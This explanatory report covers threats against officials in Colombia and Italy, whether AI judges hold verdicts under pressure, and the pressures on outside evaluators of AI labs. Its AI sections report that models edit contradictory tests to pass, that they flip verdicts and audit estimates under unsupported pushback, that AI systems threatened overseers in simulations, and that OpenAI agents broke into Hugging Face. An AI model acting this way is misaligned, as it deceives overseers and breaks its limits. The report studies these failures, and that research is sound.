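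Judges had faced similar threats for years. Dal Bó and colleagues cite figures from the International Commission of Jurists showing that 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats, while an association of court employees put the share closer to half. When court staff went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors instead of better pay. These figures don't show how many judges gave in to the threats.

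Pahl (1993), in *Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice?*, cites a study by the Andean Commission of Jurists that counted 515 cases of violence against judges and lawyers between 1979 and 1991. Only 2.1% of the cases led to a criminal sentence. The Commission identified who was responsible in 240 cases, and linked 58 of those to drug traffickers, 80 to paramilitary groups and 48 to agents of the state, including soldiers and police officers.

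### Better pay and more attacks in Italy

Italian law sets the pay of mayors and their cabinets by town population. During the 2010s, a mayor earned €1,953 a month in a town with just under 5,000 residents and €2,511, or 28.6% more, in one with just over 5,000. Cabinet members' pay more than tripled at the same threshold. In *Plata y Plomo* (2023; final version February 2026), Pulejo and Querubín compared towns just above the threshold with towns just below it, which should otherwise be very similar.

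The study used records of 2,464 criminal attacks on local officials between 2014 and 2020, collected by an Italian campaign group. The main result, according to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), is that cabinets just above the line were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer an attack. The spread in the data implies that about 5% of towns just below the line had an attack, so the risk roughly doubled.

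"Attacks" here include threats, which made up about 45% of the incidents. Most of the others damaged property. In one case, somebody set fire to the car of a cabinet member responsible for public works while it was parked outside his house. About one incident in ten was a shooting or physical assault, and criminals killed one person in seven years.

Nobody can count the bribes that officials turned down, so Pulejo and Querubín looked for signs of corruption in contracts for public works, the main legal business of mafia firms. Better-paid cabinets priced fewer contracts just below the values at which stricter rules apply. A town could award a contract worth less than €40,000 without competition, and the police checked bidders for mafia links only if a contract was worth more than €150,000. Better-paid cabinets also invited more firms to bid, and the winners subcontracted less of the work.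 Subcontracting is a common way to pay off criminal firms. Contracts for goods and services differed little between better-paid and worse-paid cabinets.

This evidence is indirect, but it fits the explanation that better-paid officials refused more often and criminals attacked them for it. Bribes in such cases were typically €2,000 to €3,000, which is less tempting to someone with a good salary to lose. Mayors already in office changed how they priced contracts only after the 2011 census raised their pay, so the money seems to have changed officials' behaviour rather than attracted more honest people. Town councillors got no pay rise at the threshold and were not attacked more often.

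The bribe-or-punishment model may explain the violence. A higher salary raises *c*, because an official who gets caught loses more. If *c* rises from 30 to 45 in the example above, the group's best response is to raise its threat from 20 to 30 and its bribe from 10 to 15.

The danger varied by region. In slides on the published version, Pulejo and Querubín show a large effect in Calabria, Campania and Sicily, where Italy's best-known mafias began. In the rest of the country, the effect was a fifth as large and could have been due to chance. Better pay may therefore be a safe way to reduce corruption where organised crime is weak.

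### Does refusing protect the official?

In Italy, refusing to yield seems to have put officials in more danger. This isn't surprising, since criminals can easily burn an official's car and hope that the owner becomes more cooperative. But only about 8% of cabinets ever suffered an attack, and this fairly small risk may be why many officials were willing to refuse.

The study isn't a full test of a refusal policy, because the officials had not announced one. Criminals had no reason to think that a threat would be useless, and they seem to have tested newcomers the most. They attacked 9.2% of cabinets in their first term and 4.9% of those in their second. The second-term rate may be lower because criminals had learned to leave stubborn mayors alone, or because some mayors had already given in.

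Pulejo and Querubín report in the final version that the effects of higher pay fade after three years. If criminals had given up on officials who kept refusing, attacks would have become rarer while contracts stayed clean. If contracts also got worse again, some officials had probably given in. Evidence from Sicily also suggests that violence works. In *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics*, Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2016) found that politicians elected in Sicily did less to oppose the mafia when there had been more violence before the election.

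Refusal can still protect officials collectively. Suppose the share of officials who always refuse rises from one-third to two-thirds in the bribe-or-punishment model. The group threatening them now has to punish twice as many people, so its best threat falls from 20 to 10 and it has to offer a bribe of 20. The favour must be worth more than 20 to the group, instead of more than 10, so groups with less at stake give up. But officials who refuse the remaining groups still suffer the punishment. An institution that tells its officials to refuse therefore needs some other way to protect them.

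### Immunity from prosecution

Immunity removes the threat of malicious charges, but it also protects officials who take bribes. Dal Bó and colleagues show that which effect is larger depends on the courts. The table gives the smallest bribe that an official with a salary of 100 would accept, if guilt costs the official 20 and the group threatens false charges that would do 20 of harm.

| Quality of the courts | Bribe needed without immunity | Bribe needed with full immunity |
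|---|---|---|
| Weak: they catch 10% of bribe-takers and dismiss 10% of false charges | 13 | 20 |
| Strong: they catch 50% of bribe-takers and dismiss 50% of false charges | 120 | 20 |

Legal immunity makes officials much cheaper to corrupt if courts are strong. If courts are weak, it makes them more expensive to corrupt, because officials no longer fear false charges and were unlikely to get caught anyway. Argentina's courts were weak when its banking system collapsed, and banks could easily take legal action against their regulators. In 2002 the central bank's new president, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity, partly because he was struggling to recruit directors. Congress refused and he resigned.

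Reddy, Schularick and Skreta (2020), in *Immunity*, measured how well 90 countries protect their politicians from prosecution. Stronger immunity was associated with more corruption, and their tests suggest that it may be a cause. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 73 democracies, they found that immunity was associated with more corruption where courts were independent, but that the relationship was less clear where courts were weak, much as the model predicts.

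In the model, immunity blocks false and true charges equally. A narrower rule could avoid much of the harm of blocking true charges. For example, the law could stop companies from suing a safety reviewer or an AI evaluator over an honest finding, while still letting prosecutors charge anyone who takes a bribe. Courts would have to decide which findings were honest, so a company could still force a reviewer to defend the honesty of hers in court. No form of immunity protects her from violence or a smear campaign.

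### Anonymous judges

Judges are harder to threaten when nobody knows who they are. In 1991 Colombia reorganised its special courts for drug and terrorism cases so that "faceless judges" could hear the cases in secret. The judges spoke from behind two-way mirrors through devices that disguised their voices, and their rulings carried a number instead of a signature. According to Pahl, threats against judges fell by 80%, and the conviction rate was an estimated 70%, compared with 10% in ordinary courts.

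Neither figure proves that anonymity worked. Colombia had also banned the extradition of its citizens, a ban the traffickers had fought hard for, and had brought former left-wing guerrillas into politics. Pahl thinks these changes did as much as anonymity to reduce the violence. The conviction rate may have risen because the courts took away many of the defendants' rights. Defendants could not get bail, and their lawyers could not question secret witnesses. Human rights advocates told Pahl that the courts had convicted student protesters and peasants as terrorists.

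Some of these abuses came from the other rules, and a court could keep its judges' names secret without hiding the witnesses. But anonymity itself is a problem for defendants, who can't find out whether an unnamed judge has a personal grudge or has taken money from the other side. Secrecy can also fail. In September 1992, gunmen in Medellín killed a faceless judge and her three bodyguards outside her home. Colombia had only 49 faceless trial judges, few enough for a determined cartel to track down.

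Faceless courts can be hard to abolish. Colombia introduced them under emergency powers and then made them permanent. Peru also called its faceless courts temporary, and Human Rights Watch's *Peru* (1995) condemned them as a violation of basic human rights. In July 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee urged Peru to abolish them, but Amnesty International reports that Peru extended them for another year that October. México Evalúa (2025) cites both countries in a paper on a Mexican bill to allow faceless judges. The Wilson Center's *Blind Justice Always Has a Face* warns that such a measure may look like an admission that the state can't protect its judges.

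### Panels and rotation

If three people decide by majority vote, a threatener has to frighten at least two of them. If each would yield 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two yield is about 22%. In the original example, where the break-even rate is 25%, threatening one such official would be profitable, but threatening the panel would not, even if threatening three people were no harder than threatening one. The advantage disappears if the members are easily frightened. If each would yield 60% of the time, a majority would yield about 65% of the time. Fear may also spread among members who share an office, so the panel could be weaker than these figures suggest.

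No study seems to have tested directly whether panels reduce threats. The nearest evidence comes from Italy, where criminals attacked mayors 759 times and councillors 349 times, even though every town has one mayor and at least ten or so councillors. A mayor was therefore more than 20 times as likely to be attacked as a councillor. But mayors also have more power than councils over the contracts that criminals want, so the difference doesn't show how often a panel would be attacked if it made the mayor's decisions.

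Panels are slower and more expensive than a single official, and each member can blame the others for a bad decision. If rejecting a product requires a unanimous vote, a company has to frighten only one member. Secret votes would make it harder to punish individuals, but they would prevent the public from finding out who had approved an unsafe product.

Rotation can mean assigning officials at random or replacing them every few years. Random assignment, which Schelling favoured for police officers, works best if the agency chooses its reviewers shortly before each decision. Regular replacement limits how long a threatener can exploit an official he has frightened, but it also gives him newcomers to try threatening. If criminals attack first-term cabinets more often because they are new, 100 Italian towns that replaced their cabinets after one term would see about 18 cabinets attacked over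 two terms, compared with 14 if the same people stayed. Both kinds of rotation also waste expertise, since a reviewer who has studied a drug for years may have to pass it to someone who has not.

### Physical security

The Colombian government gave threatened mayors bodyguards, bulletproof jackets and armoured cars, and moved some of them to safer cities. The head of the country's federation of municipalities told The Christian Science Monitor that fewer mayors had died since the FARC's ultimatum than before it, and credited these measures. But many mayors had fled by then, so fewer remained in their towns for the FARC to kill.

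Protection made it harder for mayors to do their jobs. In the state of Tolima, ten of the 47 mayors worked from the ninth floor of the governor's office, some hours from the towns they governed. Many town councils had stopped meeting, so no one checked the mayors' decisions. The mayor of Líbano stayed in his town with one bodyguard, while the mayor of Prado worked from the state capital, two hours' drive away. Neither planned to run again. A bodyguard may make an attack less likely, but living under guard makes office less appealing, so governments that protect their officials well may still struggle to replace them.

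## Do AI evaluators hold their verdicts under pressure?

AI judges have no property or career to lose, but many language models change their verdicts when someone disagrees with them, even without new evidence. Explicit threats seem to affect them less than plain insistence, but few researchers have tested threats on AI judges.

Developers use AI judges to score other models' answers, screen harmful content and supply ratings for training new models. They usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with expert-labelled examples. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, points out that this check measures how often the judge is right, but not whether it would keep its verdict if someone argued against it. Most judges today give a single verdict and are probably never challenged. That could change if, for example, people whose posts a judge removes can send an AI agent to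 argue for their return. Auditors have also begun to use language models, and their colleagues and clients can dispute a model's estimates.

### Why would a threat move a system with nothing to lose?

A human reviewer yields to a credible threat because she would suffer more by refusing. If an AI judge doesn't care about being shut down, a threat to shut it down gives it no reason to yield. But language models learn from human writing, in which frightened people often give in, so a model may respond to a threat as a frightened person would.

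In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models dilemmas about work, each with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. When the models answered as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. When asked to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, they chose it 64 times in 700. With those assumed impulses, DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under a threat of shutdown. Each of those percentages comes from only 20 conversations, and four of the seven models never took a shortcut.

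A threat can also target something the model does value. A judge that has learned to care about people might approve a dangerous product to save a hostage, even if it ignores every threat to itself.

Models also tend to give in to users who insist, a habit researchers call sycophancy. It develops because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, argues that because a model has nothing to gain or lose, other people's opinions can influence it only as information. A senior colleague who says a figure is too high may have information the model lacks, so the model has reason to check its work, but much less reason to change the figure before the colleague explains what is wrong with it.

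Insisting is also easier than threatening because the speaker has no harm to carry out, so it is worth trying even if the judge gives in only one time in a thousand. A reputation for refusing can deter threats, but it won't stop people from arguing, so an AI judge has to withstand the arguments.

### Tests of explicit threats

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a 2025 Wharton School study by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, found that neither threats nor offers of tips had a meaningful overall effect on the accuracy of five AI models. It tested a claim by Google co-founder Sergey Brin that models tend to do better if you threaten them. The researchers gave the models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. Some prompts threatened to punch the model or report it to human resources, while others offered tips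 of up to a trillion dollars. Two models did worse when the prompt was an email threatening shutdown, because they discussed the email instead of answering the question.

On individual questions, changing the prompt raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 35. Some of these swings are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 25 attempts will differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time, even with identical prompts. The researchers compared thousands of pairs of scores, so some much larger differences are likely to occur by chance.

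The Wharton test doesn't show whether an AI judge would hold an honest verdict under threat. The prompts threatened punishment for wrong answers, so a model that took them seriously had a reason to be accurate. A company that wants a false approval would instead threaten to punish the right answer. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are also several generations old.

Ozer and Nti came closer to that situation in a second experiment, in which five models wrote short programs to a specification. One of the five tests for each program contradicted the specification, so an honest agent would leave that test failing and say so. They counted editing the test, or changing the program to pass it, as cheating. Two Claude models never cheated. The other three cheated in 68% of attempts without pressure and about as often (67%) under a threat of shutdown, but in 86% when the instructions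 described repeated failure and criticism.

Ozer and Nti did not plan this comparison in advance. Their planned analysis combined the two kinds of pressure and found no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The models were writing code rather than judging, although passing a test they knew was wrong is a little like signing a false approval.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that threats changed AI reviewers' decisions less, and less consistently, than deception did. The reviewers never cited an explicit threat as their reason for approving.

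### Who can change an AI auditor's estimate?

Wang's October 2026 experiment shows whose disagreement affects a model, though it involved no threats. Each model played a senior associate at a firm auditing a fictional manufacturer and had to estimate a reserve, such as the allowance for customers who will not pay. In one case, management had set aside $850,000, while the audit team's method gave about $1.95 million. Wang used six cases, with a large and a small gap between the two figures for each of three kinds of reserve. In half the runs, the model saw only management's explanation of the gap; in the other half, it also saw three supporting documents.

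After the model gave its estimate, someone told it that the estimate was too high or too low and asked it to reconsider, without giving a reason. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and reasoning level and analysed 9,050 responses.

The table shows how often estimates changed in six of these settings. The first figure in each cell is for "too high", which favours the client, and the second is for "too low".

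| Model | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17% / 94% | 0% / 36% | 0% / 31% | 0% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% / 44% | 14% / 33% | 6% / 17% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% / 100% | 6% / 0% | 14% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% / 100% | 56% / 81% | 64% / 81% | 42% / 33% |
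| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 100% / 100% | 53% / 97% | 94% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

Some of the changes were large. When the partner said the estimate was too high, Sonnet lowered it by an average of 20% of the gap between management's figure and the team's, or about $220,000 in the example above. When the partner said it was too low, Sonnet raised it by 30% of the gap, though neither message contained new information about the client.

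Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, the partner's challenge moved the average significantly in nine of the 12 settings, and the colleague's and outside reviewer's challenges each did so in seven. After correction for multiple tests, the counts fall to eight for the partner, six for the outside reviewer and three for the colleague, so the evidence is weakest for the colleague.

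The client's CFO had much less influence. In 252 attempts, the CFO never got a GPT-6 model, Opus or Sonnet to lower its estimate. Haiku lowered its estimate in about a third of attempts, and Qwen3.8 did so in about a quarter.

Wang added the outside reviewer to test whether the models behaved this way because they trusted anyone from their own firm. The reviewer did not move the estimate significantly less than the colleague did in any setting. The models seem to distinguish people who have a stake in the result from people who don't. This is encouraging for evaluators, since the company under review is the most likely to press for a false approval. But the model can do this only if it knows who is speaking, so its operator needs to control who can send it messages and under what name.

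The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely towards the more cautious estimate. A client who wanted a smaller reserve would gain little by getting a colleague to challenge the models. But Wang warns that if reviewers only ask whether an estimate is too low, these models will keep raising their estimates and the firm will do unnecessary work.

Some of the partner's and CFO's messages also hinted at a career reward. The partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, and the CFO mentioned that the company would soon be recruiting and liked the model's work. Auditors call the prospect of a job with a client a threat to their independence, though in ordinary language it is closer to a bribe. The hints reduced the models' movement by an average of 5.8% of the gap, compared with messages that ended in an irrelevant remark of similar length. They also made the models 41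 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a manager or partner.

Both hints praised the model, so praise may explain the smaller changes for the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet. An early version of the irrelevant remark implied that the partner approved of the model's work, and it reduced movement even though it offered no reward. Wang also tested only hints, and an explicit offer of a job in return for a lower estimate might work differently.

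### How do human auditors compare?

In earlier experiments that Wang reviews, human auditors were more willing to sign off on a seriously misstated balance when a superior told them to. Peer pressure made no significant difference. Client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections, although excessive pressure led some to propose larger ones. In a 2024 study, a client's intimidation made auditors think more sceptically, so threats can backfire on people too.

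Most of the models therefore resisted the client better than the people in these experiments did, but gave way to colleagues more. Career rewards made the models more cautious, whereas the rules on auditors' independence assume that such rewards make people more likely to yield. Recent evidence on people is mixed, and one study found that career concerns made auditors more conservative about important clients.

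Wang tested no people, so the comparison with auditors is only suggestive. In the peer pressure experiments, auditors learned what their peers considered normal, while the colleague in Wang's study asked directly for a new estimate. Wang's cases also had no correct answer, so the results show how far the models' estimates moved but not whether they became less accurate.

### When the challenger keeps arguing

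Wang's challengers spoke only once, while *Jagged Judges* challenged nine models for up to ten rounds, using arguments but no threats. The 14 tasks involved judging safety, toxicity, political answers and whether a text was written by AI. Each task used either a yes-or-no verdict or a rating from 1 to 5, and a rating counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

AI evaluators changed 2–9% of their verdicts, depending on the model, when a question was repeated or trivially altered, for example by swapping the order of two arguments. They changed 25–71% in response to scripted pushback, depending on the task, and 62–91% when a second AI model wrote new arguments in response to their replies.

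These figures are near the highest the researchers observed. The range for scripted pushback matches the results of the most effective script on yes-or-no tasks, while another script changed only 2% of ratings on one five-point task. After ten rounds with an adaptive opponent, about half the verdicts had changed on average. The 62–91% range is higher, probably because it counts a verdict as changed if any of three opponents changed it.

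Repeating the same script usually added little after the second round, while an adaptive opponent kept changing more verdicts in every round. An AI judge seems more at risk from someone who keeps trying new arguments, which a language model can easily write, than from the steady pressure that can wear a person down.

The rating scale also affected how verdicts changed. Yes-or-no verdicts mostly changed at the first challenge or not at all, whereas five-point ratings drifted over several rounds, much like a target giving in to a series of small demands (salami tactics). When yes-or-no verdicts changed, they more often became stricter, while ratings more often became more lenient. A company seeking approval might therefore have more success challenging a judge that gives ratings.

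### Did the judges change their minds for the better?

Five of the six datasets had known answers. On these, 56–63% of the verdicts that changed under scripted pushback moved away from the right answer, compared with 70% under an adaptive opponent. If an adaptive opponent changed 50 of a judge's 100 verdicts, about 35 would get worse and 15 would get better, leaving the judge with about 20 more errors.

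This suggests that the arguments rarely helped judges find their mistakes. It doesn't mean that pressure draws judges towards wrong answers in particular, because if a judge is right on 65% of its items and changes verdicts at random, 65% of the changes will be for the worse.

Giving the same verdict when asked twice doesn't show that a judge will hold it under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine models when the researchers repeated questions, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the models before any argument began predicted changes better. The more evenly they were split on an item, the more likely a judge was to change its verdict on it (the average correlation was about 0.59). An operator could send such items to a person instead.

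An opponent that was the same model as the judge sometimes had an advantage. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 70% of verdicts when it argued against itself, compared with 47% against other developers' models, but Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19% of its own verdicts. Access to a copy of a judge may therefore help people find arguments that work on it, but not with every model.

The researchers chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, scripted pushback changed verdicts 5–13 percentage points less often, but an adaptive opponent changed about the same share as on the borderline items (70%). The study had no human judges for comparison. The developers of all nine models have since released newer ones.

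Reasoning before answering may help AI judges hold their verdicts. On average, Grok-4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without it. But in Wang's experiment, Gemma 4 moved further under pressure when it reasoned, so developers can't rely on reasoning alone.

### What do developers tell their models to do?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from a product's developer, then those from its users. Quoted documents and search results have no authority. If a company hides a threat in a report that an AI judge is grading, the judge should treat the threat as part of the report, not as an instruction. In March 2026, OpenAI restated that the chain of command is at the core of the document.

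The rules also cover emotional appeals. If a user says that thousands of people will die unless the model complies, that should not change how the model interprets a higher-level rule. The model doesn't have to work out whether the message is a threat or a warning. OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing self-preservation as a goal, so a threat of shutdown should give them no reason to yield.

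The chain of command helps less when someone disputes a verdict without asking the judge to break a rule. If a developer tells a judge to flag toxic comments and a user insists that a particular comment is harmless, the user and the judge disagree only about how the instruction applies. OpenAI tells its models not to say yes to everything, but the judge still has to decide whether the user's objection is valid. The chain of command also gives the judge little protection from the developer, whose instructions outrank the user's.

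Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favors good judgment over fixed rules, but makes an exception where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". This is essentially the argument for a refusal policy. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the document never explicitly discusses functional decision theory. But developers can justify a refusal policy without that theory.

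Anthropic also wants Claude to stay committed to safety when someone tries to convince it that harmful behaviour is justified, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people with the authority to check and correct it. An AI judge that follows both rules should resist persuasion by the company it is judging but not obstruct a legitimate review of its work.

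Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect its rules, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude. Operators also can't rely on a model's answers about what it would do. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 of Ozer and Nti's dilemmas, but cheated on 86% of their coding tasks. Wang recommends testing a model under pressure before deploying it and again after every update.

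### Should a judge change its verdict only for new evidence?

Wang proposes telling AI auditors to respond to any unsupported challenge by asking for evidence, and to keep their estimate unchanged until they receive it. The auditor wouldn't have to work out whether the challenger is a partner or a client, and a threat wouldn't change the estimate because it isn't evidence. Wang has not tested this instruction, but Ozer and Nti tested a similar one on seven models working as coding agents. They told the models that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the models cheated in 280 attempts, although five had cheated often without the instruction. Half the attempts included the message about repeated failure and criticism. However, the coding agents had a clear rule to follow, whereas a judge has to decide what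 counts as evidence.

Taken literally, the rule would also prevent some legitimate corrections. Suppose an AI judge misreads 1.2 deaths per thousand patients as 12. Someone who points this out isn't offering new evidence, because the correct figure was already in the file. Training a model to resist pressure could also make it too stubborn. Wang cites research by Ma and colleagues that found suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at changing their minds when they should. The models in Wang's experiment did respond to evidence, and a good rule should preserve that ability. In most settings, the three supporting documents brought their first estimates 20–70% closer to management's figure.

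A less strict rule would also let the judge reconsider if someone identifies a specific error that the judge can check. But an adaptive opponent can invent errors, some of them convincing. To reduce this risk, an operator could give the claim and the original evidence to a fresh copy of the judge. The copy would not see who made the claim, how often they had complained or what they had threatened. This would remove the pressure, but a clever false argument could still fool the copy, so the operator would also need to limit the number of appeals.

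How strict the rule should be depends partly on who is likely to object. In the example with 100 verdicts, blocking every change would save 35 correct verdicts and prevent 15 corrections. But Meta's researchers challenged right and wrong verdicts alike. In practice, people may object more often when the judge is wrong, and then more of the changes a strict rule blocks would be useful corrections. If companies contest every rejection, the experiment is a better guide and a strict rule looks more attractive.

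A judge that never changes its own verdict can still be corrected if an authorised person can overrule it. The record then shows what the judge concluded, who overruled it and why. This is safer than letting a reviewer persuade the judge to change its verdict. When the models in Wang's experiment changed their estimates, they usually recalculated them from the case documents and mentioned the reviewer in only a minority of cases. Anyone who read only the final explanation would think that the model and the reviewer had reached the same figure independently. Wang therefore recommends keeping the whole exchange, including every challenge and override.

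Threateners can then turn to the person with the power to overrule the judge, who does have a career to lose.

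## What pressure falls on people who evaluate AI, and what protects them?

An outsider can evaluate an unreleased AI system only if its developer agrees. Most of the pressure on evaluators comes from this dependence, and a company may benefit from it without threatening anyone. Open threats also occur in the industry, as when, in early 2026, the US Department of Defense tried to make Anthropic change its terms of use. In some simulations, AI systems have threatened the people in charge of them.

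### Threats and dependence

Each kind of pressure becomes a threat only when somebody attaches a demand to it.

| Pressure | What the evaluator stands to lose | When it becomes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Use of models, records and offices | The company will withdraw access unless a finding changes |
| Contract limits | The right to publish | The company will withhold its consent unless the evaluator softens a conclusion |
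| Future work | Fees and later assessments | The company will hire someone else unless the result is favourable |
| Legal action | Money and time | The company will sue over an honest finding |
| Government action | Contracts, licences and other customers | Officials will punish a refusal to change a judgment |

An investigation of OpenAI shows how evaluators can depend on a company even when it doesn't threaten them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, examine its records. According to a Reuters account in The Indian Express, a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their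 report. The researchers also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that worry about developers no longer inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A policy of refusing threats doesn't help here, because that worry could influence them without OpenAI making a demand they could refuse.

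Their caution may have been reasonable. Suppose a full report is worth 100 to the public, softening it removes 5, and publishing it in full makes the evaluators 10 percentage points less likely to be invited back. If the next report would also be worth 100, softening this one loses 5 but gains an expected 10. However, the same calculation would justify softening the next report too, and readers who learn of the habit will trust all the reports less.

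Evaluators may depend on AI developers for both money and access to models, and the money is easier to replace. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it may be able to do without any one company's fees. But only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

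### The employees who help evaluators

Outside evaluators also rely on people inside the company, who can lose their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood, said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to it for work and had been unable to get the IT department to disconnect it.

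OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. According to an internal memo, the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

A dismissal is a threat only if it comes with a demand. But the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, who can't easily check either account. If those colleagues believe Korbak lost his job for helping METR, they will be careful around METR, even if OpenAI's account is correct. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, punishing one official frightens the next in the same way, though here the company may not have intended it.

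### The argument over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

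By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of any report. It said it redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

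The companies' worry is fair, because an evaluator who has seen how one laboratory trains its models could save a rival a great deal of work. But the details a company most wants to protect may also be the evidence that a model is dangerous, so a company allowed to guard every secret can weaken almost any finding.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, such as control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. No law settled what those conditions should be. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in late September, called for independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators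 should see or how they should report it.

### What METR got at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the categories Anthropic can redact are narrow and fixed in advance.

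Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the third. Evaluators in the first tier do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish, while those in the second see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

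Trying out a new evaluator before trusting it with secrets is sensible. But SecureBio now has a reason to write a review that Anthropic likes, because Anthropic will read it before deciding whether to promote SecureBio. Publishing the criteria for promotion beforehand would reduce that incentive.

### What OpenAI's four assessors got

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised evaluators employee-like access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors, each with different terms.

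Of the engagements whose length is stated, the longest is that of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

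Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff involved. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish each request and the answer. It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

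METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment depends on agreement about its scope. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

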